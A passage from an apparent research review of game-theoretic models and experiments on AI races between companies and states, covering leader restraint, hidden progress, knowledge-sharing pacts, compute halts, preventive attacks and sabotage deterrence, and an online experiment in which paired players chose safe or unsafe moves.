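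The restraint prediction assumes that a longer lead gives the leader more room to be careful. In this model, a longer lead also means that the leader gives up more growth by waiting, because the follower takes longer to catch up. We can see this by changing only the length of the lead in the example above and assuming that the follower will cooperate once it catches up.

| Lead | Leader's total if it waits | Leader's total if it races |
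|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.370 | 0.345 |
| 0.2 | 0.353 | 0.345 |
| 0.3 | 0.344 | 0.345 |
| 0.5 | 0.337 | 0.345 |

The leader waits if its lead is less than about 0.29 and races permanently if it is longer. A sponsor that raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 would therefore cause the leader to race instead of waiting. Helping the follower would shorten the wait and reduce what the leader gives up by waiting. Above the upper cutoff, though, danger is high enough that a leader on the threshold never prefers to race permanently, no matter how long its lead.

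In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader's choice depends on its distance above the threshold as well as on its lead. When safety research is far behind, the leader keeps racing permanently, because a pause would leave it exposed to disaster for a long time while its profits did not grow. When safety research is closer, the leader pauses while the follower catches up. In some positions it races a little further before pausing. So the same transfer could have different effects early and late in a race.

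This conflicts with the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a longer lead always allows the leader to be safer. In their model, a lead is useful only for winning, so the leader can give up any lead beyond what it needs to win in order to take more precautions. In this model, extra capability always brings extra profit, so the leader has no lead to spare. This assumption seems closer to the position of a company selling AI services, while Armstrong and colleagues' assumption may fit a state that wants one decisive advantage.

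In this model, safety research has a more reliable effect than extra capability for either company. If the risk above the threshold is constant at 0.9, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.75 lowers the cutoffs to 0.25 and 0.5, and permanent racing by both companies is no longer an equilibrium. Patience also favours pacing when danger grows with distance, because patient companies give more weight to the larger risks they would face later. Money from investors who want quick returns could therefore weaken a leader's restraint while lengthening its lead.

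### When companies can hide their progress

The model so far assumes that each company sees its rival's capability immediately. But AI companies often use new models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and revealing it. A company that secretly races during this delay gains a lead equal to the delay multiplied by 1 − *g*. By the time its rival notices and starts racing, the lead is permanent.

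If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the delay. If it is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any delay. Between the cutoffs, if the risk has a low enough ceiling, pacing survives only a short delay. With the numbers above and a constant risk of 0.9, the longest tolerable delay is about 0.61 units of time, long enough to build a secret lead of about 0.30.

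Companies could therefore benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies admit evaluators from an outside organisation such as METR, which assesses the risks of advanced AI. A sponsor could make this access a condition of its support. This might encourage restraint more than extra compute would, because it also reassures the rival.

### When a follower gives up, spends more or gambles

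A leader's caution is of limited use if its follower becomes reckless. Many economic models of patent races instead predict that a company far behind will stop funding research because it is unlikely to win the patent. The hope that a large transfer will end a race relies on this mechanism. But patent races usually lack a shared risk of disaster, and losing a patent rarely threatens a company the way losing a military race can threaten a state.

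*Military Technology Races* (Koubi, 1999) gives the example of the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American missile-defence programme of the 1980s. Had it succeeded, it could have greatly reduced the value of the Soviet nuclear arsenal and left the United States dominant. A follower facing a loss like this has more reason to keep going. *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements* (Koubi, 1998) presents an earlier model in which the leader still outspends the follower, but both spend more as the follower catches up, and states tend to spend most when they are level. So help for a military follower may raise spending on both sides.

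Besides spending more, a follower can deploy what it already has before it understands the dangers. Stafford and colleagues model this with two states whose knowledge of a technology grows by chance through three levels. At each level, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, from the second level, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At the third level, the technology is completely safe. Compared with winning, losing lowers a state's payoff by its enmity and a disaster lowers it by 1, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

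Suppose the leader is at the second level and the follower is at the first. The follower can deploy only a crude version at the limit of its understanding. If it catches up, it can achieve the same performance with a design it understands better. In one illustration, this lowers the chance of disaster from 11% to 1% per attempt.

The follower's choice depends on its enmity multiplied by the chance that one attempt with the crude version will end the race, in victory or disaster. In the illustration, both states wait for the safe technology if this product is no more than 0.02. For example, if one attempt has a 12% chance of ending the race, enmity has to be below about 0.17 for both to wait. When the product is somewhat higher, the follower still waits while behind, but both states deploy the crude version once they are level, so catching up raises the risk. When the product is higher still,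 the follower gambles while behind, and Stafford and colleagues find that the risk falls if the follower catches up.

They compare this with runners near the end of a race. A runner far behind gives up, and runners who are level can hope to win fairly. A runner a little way behind can win only by cutting a corner. The leader may deploy early itself to end the race before such a rival causes a disaster, which is similar to the motive for a preventive attack.

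This complicates the finding that bringing a follower level usually makes a race more dangerous. When the follower is very hostile, a small gift could be the worst choice if it makes a hopeless technology good enough to gamble on. A larger gift could make the follower careful again. Likewise, taking away a little of a follower's capability may leave it desperate, while taking away more may make it give up.

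The type of transfer probably matters too. In the model, extra knowledge lets a follower build more powerful systems and deploy existing ones more safely. Stafford and colleagues think hardware and skilled engineers may have similar effects, but a state seems less likely to learn how to avoid accidents from chips alone.

States in the model cannot choose how much effort to put into research. Stafford and colleagues expect that if they could, effort and corner-cutting would peak near the point where the follower is about to give up, since a small gain could then decide whether the race continues. This conjecture suggests that a transfer meant to discourage a rival could be most dangerous when the rival is close to giving up. Stafford and colleagues would rather reduce enmity than adjust the gap, because greater enmity never lowers the risk in their model, whereas widening or narrowing the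 gap can raise or lower it.

### How making a technology safer can raise the risk

Giving a competitor safety knowledge may not make a race safer, even though it seems the least dangerous thing to give. The main reason for doubt is risk compensation, in which the competitor responds to better safety by taking more risks. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, this added risk can cancel or even outweigh the benefit of the knowledge.

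In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version a state can build has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster at each attempt, there is an equilibrium in which neither state deploys anything while one is ahead, and both deploy the weaker, safer version if they become level. If the chance is below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they can. Research that lowers the chance from 21% to 16% therefore makes each attempt safer but raises the overall risk, because the states make many more dangerous attempts. Only further improvements steadily reduce the overall risk, because they can't make the states any less careful.

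This reversal is less likely between bitter rivals, because they may already be deploying their most dangerous systems. Shared safety knowledge may therefore do more good between hostile states than between moderately friendly ones, although hostile states are probably less willing to share it.

Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back small safety improvements until they add up to a large one, or work on making a weaker version of a technology safer so that states choose it instead. Their example is fully autonomous weapons, which major military powers have avoided partly because a mistake could kill civilians or escalate a crisis. Partial progress on safety might persuade governments that these weapons were safe enough to use while serious dangers remained.

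*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* finds a milder form of risk compensation. If safety research becomes 25% more productive and three competing companies keep their original speed, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 63%. But the companies respond by speeding up, so it falls only to 66%. One likely reason the effect is milder is that these companies can adjust their speed gradually, while the states choose between a few versions of a technology, so a small improvement can change their choice completely. Companies deciding whether to release a particular model may sometimes face a choice more like the states'.

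### Why knowledge can buy restraint when money cannot

A leader can also strengthen its follower on purpose, in exchange for the follower staying out of the most dangerous part of the race. Stafford and Trager show that such a pact can hold without a higher authority to enforce it.

In their model, two states gradually accumulate knowledge about AI, and every discovery has some immediate value. At some unknown point, one more discovery produces a transformative system that benefits its owner and harms the other state. Research also occasionally causes accidents that hurt both. Under the pact, the follower stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the pact, both abandon it and resume the race.

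The leader can be certain that it will be first, and the follower gets useful technology without paying for research. Both face fewer accidents, because only one of them is experimenting and the discoveries it shares have already been tested. Stafford and Trager compare this exchange with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers civilian nuclear technology to states that renounce nuclear weapons.

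Paying the follower in cash may not work, though it seems simpler than sharing knowledge. The gap grows while the follower isn't researching or receiving knowledge. Eventually the follower is too far behind to threaten a race, and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The follower can foresee this, so it would start racing shortly before the payments stopped. The leader can foresee that too, so it would stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning can repeat all the way back to the first day, so that neither agrees to the deal. A single large payment fails because the follower can take the money and race anyway. Sharing knowledge avoids both problems because it keeps the follower close enough to return to the race if the leader cheats.

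Cash does work in some cases, particularly when discoveries are so rare that the leader will need to keep paying for a long time. In some cases, only cash works. The leader could also compensate the follower by letting it use a finished system without learning how the system works. This would probably have the same weakness as cash, since the leader could cut off access once the follower had fallen too far behind to object.

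The size of the gap can decide whether sharing works. If the everyday benefits of AI are small, a follower that is far enough behind will drop out or accept a deal. If they are larger, even a distant follower wants to continue its research, and the leader will share only with a follower that could plausibly overtake it. In one illustration, where losing the race costs a state 4 in every later period and winning gains it 1, the outcomes are as follows:

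- With a gap of one discovery, the follower refuses because it has a good chance of winning.
- With a gap of two, both prefer the pact.
- With a gap of three or more, the leader refuses because it will probably win anyway.

Lowering the harm of defeat from 4 to 1 makes the pact impossible. The follower would then accept the pact at any gap, but a race is no longer bad enough for the leader to share its discoveries to avoid it. High stakes can therefore help the two sides agree, although they also make a race more dangerous if the talks fail.

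A sponsor's transfer can therefore destroy a bargain without starting a fight. If the gap is two, export controls that widen it to three would remove the leader's reason to offer anything, and aid that narrows it to one would remove the follower's reason to accept. But if the follower's accidents would severely harm the leader, the leader may keep sharing however far ahead it is, just to stop the follower from experimenting.

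Such pacts don't always require perfect monitoring. Stafford and Trager examine one case in which the follower can research in secret and another in which the leader can hide its discoveries, and find conditions under which the pact holds in each. For example, a follower may not cheat if the transformative system is probably a long way off, since it would have to pay for its own research and risk causing an accident that exposed its cheating.

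### What one careful company achieves, and what a common rule would add

The benefit of restraint depends partly on how many competitors join in. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates this effect for the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In its main scenario, with a 75% probability of catastrophe, the three competing companies get through this period in 18 months.

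A shared rule that maximised the companies' joint value would lower capability research to 0.06% of compute. The same period would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would be 6%. The period is only about four times as long because compute doubles every six months in the model, so a slower company has far more compute at each later stage. The best rule that delays the companies by no more than 12 months lowers the probability to 47%.

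If only one company adopts the 0.06% limit, its two rivals lower their own research from 50% to 35% of compute, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. This reduction is only 27% of what the common rule would achieve, because each rival still gains by arriving before the other.

The limited benefit weakens the case for a counterweight meant mainly to set an example. A sponsor could instead use its support to bring all the leading companies under the same limit. Safety audits alone wouldn't do this, so *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* predicts that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary safety commitments of September 2026, will not slow the race.

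In an ideal case, full publication would have the same effect as a common rule. If every company published its capability findings immediately, no company could get ahead, and research by any of them would move the whole industry closer to danger. Each would then have reason to slow to the pace that is best for all of them together. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, evenly matched teams drop all their precautions because a team can still get ahead by being less careful.

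In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, which restores part of the reward for speed. Foreign rivals can also read what they publish. Unlike publication, Stafford and Trager's pact preserves the leader's advantage while the follower stays out of the race.

All these figures are illustrative, because the 18 months and 75% come from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%. The common rule still has an advantage, but its size depends heavily on the starting assumption.

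### How many months a leader can halt and stay ahead

A rule that binds only one country's companies leaves their foreign rivals free to race. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a foreign follower that is six months behind to its model. If the companies could spend only 0.06% of their compute on capability research, the follower would overtake them after about 13.6 months. To stay ahead until they finish, the companies would have to spend at least about 0.85%.

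A leader that stops completely might expect to lose a six-month lead in six months. In Gan's main scenario it stays ahead for 12. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress from *diffusion*, the spread of ideas from the leader, and this source dries up as the follower approaches a leader that has stopped. If the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed, the catch-up time is

ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*,

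where *δ* is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month, and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. For example, if *u* is 3.9 and *δ* is 0.132, the follower needs 12 months. By contrast, a follower that has kept the same six-month distance through its own research alone catches up in 6 months, and one with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4. Two leads of the same length can therefore allow very different amounts of restraint.

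If the leader spends its 12-month halt on safety research while the follower races, the probability of a global catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%. This result assumes that the danger from both countries ends when the first one finishes, perhaps because the winner can protect everyone. If the follower's programme stays dangerous until it finishes too, the probability falls only from 99% to 94%. Whether the follower can cause a disaster after losing is as important here as in the simpler models.

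Denying resources or knowledge to the follower makes a longer halt possible. Gan compares three changes under the more favourable assumption that danger ends when the first country finishes.

| Change to the follower | Longest halt that keeps the lead | Probability of catastrophe if the leader uses all of it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months | 29% |
| Growth of its research capacity halved | 13.4 months | 24% |
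| Its own research slowed by 25% | 13.5 months | 24% |
| Diffusion halved | 15.2 months | 18% |

The first two changes represent limits on hardware, and the third represents better protection of the leader's ideas. They may not be equally costly or achievable, so the table doesn't show which policy is best. More than half of the benefit of halving diffusion comes from the leader's decision to spend the extra time on safety. If the leader still halts for only 12 months, the probability falls to 25%, not 18%.

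Some forms of restraint backfire even when the leader is sincere. Gan considers a rule that slows the leader whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling. The rule lowers the leader's probability of catastrophe from 75% to 65% when the follower is left out of the model, but raises the global probability from 80% to 97% when the follower is included and races. This is because the rule slows the leader mainly near the end, when AI is most capable and most dangerous, which gives a follower with weaker safety practices time to catch up. Spreading the delay over the whole period works better. If the leader uses 5% of its compute for capability research and 25% for safety throughout, the global probability falls to 41%.

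The two countries could also halt together, which would keep the gap fixed and let both continue safety research. A joint halt of 24 months lowers the probability of catastrophe to 7%, again assuming that danger ends when the first country finishes. But compute keeps growing during the halt, so a country that secretly resumed research would progress faster than it could have at the start. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the halt, but only 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two years, even though the visible gap hasn't changed.

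Deterring a breach then requires more and more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than the countries gain from the agreement. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and a verified commitment by the follower to match the leader's safety research extends it to 25.5 months. These figures depend on assumed national values and costs, so they illustrate the mechanism and do not predict how long a treaty would last.

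In the same example, giving the follower as much compute as the leader would prevent the agreement from starting, because a six-month lead would leave too little time to respond to cheating. Halving the cost of monitoring would make the agreement possible again. A sponsor that wants to strengthen a follower and keep a joint halt possible would therefore need to improve verification before supplying the chips.

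## Models of a shift in power between states: when a transfer provokes sabotage or war

In the models so far, a follower can race, gamble or give up. A state can also attack its rival's AI programme, or the rival itself, before the programme succeeds. Theories of war suggest that a transfer can make such an attack attractive even if the recipient has threatened nobody.

### Why a state may attack a rival that is growing stronger

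War is costly, so two states that agree on who would probably win should both prefer a settlement that reflects the likely result. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) identifies the commitment problem as one reason they may fight anyway. No higher authority can make a state that is growing stronger keep to its current offer later.

Suppose the favoured state and its rival divide a flow of benefits, such as territory or influence, worth 1 in every period. A war would settle the division permanently, and the rival has a 0.5 chance of winning it. War would also lower the rival's payoff by 0.1 in every period. The rival values each period at 0.9 times the one before, so receiving 1 in every period is worth 10 in total. War now is therefore worth 4.0 to the rival, or (0.5 − 0.1) × 10.

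A transfer to the favoured state will cut the rival's chance of winning a war to 0.2 from the next period onwards, when war will be worth only 1.0 to the rival. If the favoured state uses its new strength fully, its later offers will just match that value. To prevent a war today, it can give up at most the whole flow for one period. Peace is then worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.9 to the rival, less than war today, so the rival attacks. If the transfer cuts the rival's chance only to 0.45, peace can be worth 4.15, and the rival has no reason to attack. The rival attacks if the transfer cuts its chance below about 0.43.

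This threshold depends on the assumption that the favoured state keeps everything the two sides later save by not fighting. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) instead assumes that the weakened state keeps these savings. The table compares the two assumptions when the favoured state would also lose 0.1 per period from war.

| Rival's future chance of winning | Most that peace can be worth if the favoured state keeps the savings | Most that peace can be worth if the rival keeps them | Value of war now |
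|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 4.15 | 5.95 | 4.0 |
| 0.30 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| 0.20 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 4.0 |

Under Powell's assumption, the threshold falls to about 0.23, so the rival accepts a much larger loss of power before it attacks. Powell shows that bargaining fails when power shifts within one period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is the total to be divided minus the combined amount the two states could secure by fighting. In the example, the surplus is 2, because the flow is worth 10 and each state could secure 4.

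The speed of the shift therefore matters as well as its size. If the rival's chance fell to 0.2 in four steps (0.44, 0.37, 0.29 and 0.2), the favoured state could avoid war even on Fearon's assumption, but it would have to give up at least 94% of the flow in every period until the shift was complete. Delivering chips gradually may provoke a rival less than delivering them all at once, but only if the favoured state makes concessions in the meantime.

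A more damaging war is not always a better deterrent. If war reduced each state's payoff by 0.2 per period, the threshold would fall from 0.23 to 0.02 under Powell's assumption, but only from 0.43 to 0.42 under Fearon's. This is because the favoured state could later exploit the rival's greater reluctance to fight. However, if war reduced the rival's payoff by more than 0.4 per period, the rival would not attack under either assumption, however large the shift.

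The rival in this account attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect an invasion. Fearon gives the example of German leaders in 1914, who worried about Russia's growing military power. A stronger Russia could have pursued a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, and no one could have enforced a promise not to. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany more willing to risk war but doubts that it caused the war by itself.

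A rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away part of its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make compensating gains, and sometimes did. Stafford and Trager propose a pact in which a leader passes older discoveries to its follower. Such a pact could serve a similar purpose in AI.

### Whether rivals can see the shift

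A transfer is a choice, unlike the shift in power in Fearon's example, so the threat of an attack might prevent it. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) shows that peace prevails if rivals can see a military investment perfectly, because a state does not make a large investment that it knows would provoke an attack. If the investment can stay hidden, the state may try to complete it before its rival can react. The rival knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence, even if the state has built nothing.

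AI development is partly visible to rivals. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Brundage thinks tracking the most advanced chips is feasible because few companies make them, but doubts that outward signs alone can reveal what the chips are doing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. A public grant of chips is therefore closer to Debs and Monteiro's visible investment, while a secret improvement in training methods is closer to their hidden one.

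Uncertainty about how much a known development will change the balance of power may make war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* models states that must estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. The commitment problem can still cause war, but less often than in models where states know the shifts in advance. This may apply to AI for now, since policymakers who regard superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to start a war over it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that the danger of war will grow if a rival's AI is visibly and rapidly improving itself.

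### Why the case for racing also predicts an attack

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to the period before one state builds superintelligence, an AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. It argues that the commitment problem creates a significant risk of war. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion, starting from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race.

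The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument. A rival that shared these assumptions would see the leader's project as a threat to its survival, particularly if superintelligence could disable the rival's nuclear weapons. It might think that attacking data centres and chip factories before the project was complete was less dangerous than waiting, and might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited.

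Katzke and Futerman identify three exceptions:

- The rival does not realise how important superintelligence is, which contradicts one of the assumptions behind the race.
- The leader keeps its project secret, which is probably impossible at the necessary scale.
- The rival believes it can win, which requires a close race.

A successful transfer would remove the third exception. The transfer's sponsor wants the favoured state's lead to be secure, but a rival that sees no chance of winning has less reason to hold off on sabotage or war. Statements of intent can add to the danger. Katzke and Futerman point out that Amodei has called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which gives China and Russia grounds to worry.

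The argument depends on a sudden jump in power. Katzke and Futerman accept that if military capability improved gradually, other states could keep pace or intervene before the advantage became decisive. This fits Powell's finding that bargaining fails when power shifts both quickly and substantially. The case for an attack and the case for racing to be first are therefore both weakest if AI gives its owner a series of modest military improvements.

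### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some strategists hope that the fear of an attack will prevent a race. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a state should expect its rivals to sabotage any aggressive bid for AI dominance, and that this should discourage such bids. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which the threat of sabotage alone might persuade states to restrain themselves. The sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains.

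Debs and Monteiro's result offers some support for this idea, since a state that expects an attack has reason not to seek a large advantage. But the arrangement is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. A transfer could undermine both conditions if the sponsor helps the favoured state conceal its research or protect its data centres. The rival may soon be unable to intervene, so it has a reason to act while it still can. This is another form of the commitment problem.

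Protection may still deter an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. Mueller, in the RAND and Perry World House collection, recommends considering active defences, concealment, stronger facilities and spare capacity. But these are expensive, and an attacker can look for whatever remains exposed, including laboratories, power supplies and individual researchers. Mueller also warns that if an attacker has little to lose, even a small chance of success may make an attack worth trying. Threats of retaliation are less useful against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish.

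It is uncertain whether sabotage would work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a major programme. Missile strikes on data centres might do more damage, but the leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. The threat of sabotage is therefore most believable when the danger is already obvious, and by then it may be too late for a limited response.

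Even a stable arrangement would leave much of the shared risk of disaster in place. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, such an arrangement would probably be safer than an international arms race, but countries could still build dangerous, misaligned systems.

### When both states would rather pause

States may also hold back because they fear AI itself. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two states that each choose to race or to pause for maximum safety. A state that pauses can still win, but a state that races has an advantage over a rival that pauses. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that harms both. A safe victory is worth 1, and *C* measures how bad a catastrophe would be in the same units.

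The table gives the results when a safe defeat is worth 0 and decisiveness is 10.

| Capability gap | Low *C* | Middle range of *C* | High *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both race if *C* is below 1.6 | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Both pause if *C* is above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Both race if *C* is below 2.8 | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Both pause if *C* is above 4.3 |
| 0.3 | Only the follower races if *C* is below 3.9 | None | Both pause if *C* is above 3.9 |

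A small lead can prevent a pause or make one easier, depending on *C*. When *C* is 2, two equal states could agree to pause if they trusted each other, but with a gap of 0.1 the follower would race whatever the leader did, so the leader would race too. When *C* is 5, the same gap helps, because both states pause without needing to trust each other. To predict the effect of a modest transfer, a sponsor would need to know how seriously both governments take the risk of catastrophe.

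With a gap of 0.3, the leader always pauses. If *C* is low, the follower still races, but it wins only about 18% of the time, so the chance of catastrophe is 2.7% instead of the 15% when both race. This is a version of the restraint prediction, but it relies on the favourable assumptions that only the winner can cause a catastrophe and that the follower cannot attack the leader. The commitment problem would give the follower the strongest motive to attack when the gap is large.

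Lower decisiveness makes a pause easier to sustain. If decisiveness is 5 instead of 10, two equal states both race only if *C* is below about 0.8, and both pause without needing trust if *C* is above about 2.2. Reducing the value of victory also helps, for example by sharing its benefits with the loser.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing expert warnings, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. These are signs of growing concern, but they do not show that any government thinks a catastrophe would be several times as bad as victory would be good.

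### Whether a lead would be decisive, and for how long

The danger of a preventive attack depends largely on what rivals expect the leader to gain. Fearon's theory explains why such an attack could be rational, but he doubts that AI would change the balance between nuclear powers enough to justify one. In the RAND and Perry World House collection, he argues that a state with advanced AI would still be vulnerable to nuclear retaliation. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous.

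To escape this vulnerability, the leader would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or block almost every means of delivering them. A disarming attack would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test together. The rival could make such an attack harder by using decoys, moving its weapons unpredictably and hiding them in new places. Better missile defences might encourage the rival to smuggle bombs in instead.

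If Fearon is right, AI might help a state seize marginal territory, but that state still could not safely conquer a nuclear power. In terms of the commitment problem, nuclear weapons limit how much bargaining power a rival can lose and make war very destructive. Both effects make a preventive attack less likely. They also weaken the case for a transfer meant to secure military dominance, since the favoured state would gain less from its lead.

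There are two main objections. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* questions whether people can judge what a far more intelligent system could do, and compares people who try to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Mueller points out that leaders act on their beliefs, which may be wrong. A government that expects its nuclear weapons to become useless may attack even if they would have remained effective, so Fearon's technical argument reassures a rival only if its leaders accept it.

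A lead may also be temporary, and some analysts expect espionage to erase it. This might make a rival more willing to wait, but the leader would then expect to weaken. Suppose the rival's chance of winning a war falls to 0.2 for one period and then returns to 0.5. If the leader fights during that period, it can expect 7.0, or (0.8 − 0.1) × 10. If it keeps the peace, it can expect at most 6.4, because it would receive the whole flow for one period and then have to concede the rival's war value of 4.0. The leader would therefore rather fight while it is ahead, and a rival that foresaw this would have a reason to attack first.

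Mueller notes that a state with AGI might attack to preserve its advantage. But AGI would probably take more than a few years to spread through major economies and armed forces, so its first owner might not be able to exploit it immediately. China might also prefer to let American companies make the breakthrough, steal or copy their work, and then put it to better use. Attacking those companies would undermine this strategy.

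### The case for seeking a lead anyway

People who favour a lead can reply that holding back is more dangerous if the rival races regardless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct this position in *Against racing to AGI* before criticising it. The position is that AGI is feasible soon, it would give its owner a decisive advantage, national security depends on who obtains this advantage, and some rival is racing or probably will.

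They illustrate the argument with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 if both states hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does. But if racing alone carried more than a one-in-four chance of provoking an attack, and the resulting war had a payoff of 0, a state would do better to hold back as long as its rival did too. If the rival raced, racing would still be better. The best choice in this example then depends on what the rival does, which is why the two sides of this debate disagree so strongly about China's intentions.

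Supporters of a lead also argue that it helps safety. Researchers may need very capable models to learn how to align them, and those models may eventually do much of the research, in which case slower development would also delay progress on safety. This is a reasonable objection to a long unilateral pause, but it doesn't reduce a rival's incentive to attack.

Kreps, in the RAND and Perry World House collection, argues that the most dangerous period may be the one before AGI arrives, when states are unsure of each other's capabilities and intentions. Kreps suggests that faster and more transparent development could shorten this period and reduce miscalculation. Brundage regards speed itself as dangerous and warns that a state might strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. Kreps's argument also depends on transparency, which competitors have reason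 to avoid.

A leader could instead try to make its promises more believable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could commit not to dominate its adversaries if AI gave it a decisive advantage. If adversaries were confident that the United States would gain such an advantage and want to exploit it, making a believable commitment would be difficult and might require technical breakthroughs. If they were less certain, which is more realistic according to the paper, such commitments could keep their fears below the level that would lead them to attack. A sponsor therefore has reason to secure these commitments before its favoured state's lead looks unbeatable.

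## Experiments and strategy exercises: how people and AI models behave when ahead or behind

Formal models predict that a follower may give up, copy a careful leader or, if it is capable and hostile enough, gamble. Experiments and strategy exercises record how people or AI models behave in these positions. The evidence that racers respond to risky moves by taking risks themselves is better than the evidence that a lead makes anyone careful. But players in the main AI race experiment earned their own positions, so its results bear only indirectly on what happens when a racer is given a lead from outside.

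### Risk-taking in earlier contests

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reviews economic research on how people behave in tournaments and notes that contestants often take more risks when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes most of the reward.

In *Risk-Taking Tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka (2010) found that the choice between a safe and a risky strategy depends on the size of the lead and on whether the two contestants' gambles tend to succeed together. If they do, a leader can protect its position by copying the follower's gamble. In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero (2012) studied professional weightlifters and found that those just behind the leaders took the greatest risks. This resembles the prediction that a follower gambles when it is close behind and gives up when it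 is far behind. However, a weightlifter who fails harms nobody else, and a single lift differs from a long race in which each risk also increases speed.

### A race between pairs of people

Fernández Domingos and Han built a game closer to an AI race. They recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, then saw each other's move, progress and accumulated risk. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average and the players didn't know which round would be the last.

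An unsafe move always earned more in the round than a safe one: 2.4 units instead of 1 against a safe rival, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. At the end, the player who had gone furthest won 100 units, or 50 if the players were level. But a winner could suffer a setback that wiped out all its earnings from the race. The chance of this was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner with six unsafe moves out of nine had a 40% chance of losing everything.

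Two players who always moved safely could expect 59 units each. Two who always moved unsafely could expect 61 each in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. So in the two riskier groups, both players would have gained if both had moved safely. Yet 56% of moves in those groups after the first round were unsafe, compared with 64% in the 10% group.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected players to be more careful with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, and players' general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to influence their moves. The results supported neither prediction. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, played less safely than the other two. But 69% of that group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group, and the difference in play is no longer statistically significant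 once the analysis accounts for nationality, age, sex and the influence of paired players on each other.

The better-known findings come from an exploratory analysis, in which the researchers looked for patterns they had not predicted, which makes chance findings more likely. The analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

Its strongest pattern is that players answered unsafe moves with unsafe moves. If a player had just moved safely, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of the player moving unsafely by about 1.83 (*e*^0.607, where 0.607 is the coefficient). The odds are the chance of an unsafe move divided by the chance of a safe one, so a 50% chance of an unsafe move would become 65%.

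A second analysis, which allows each pair its own general level of unsafe play, gives a smaller coefficient of 0.282 with a *p*-value of 0.057. (A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05.) The smaller coefficient suggests that some of the apparent retaliation may reflect differences between pairs, though retaliation could itself have caused some of those differences.

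### Why the experiment says little about a lead that someone else provides

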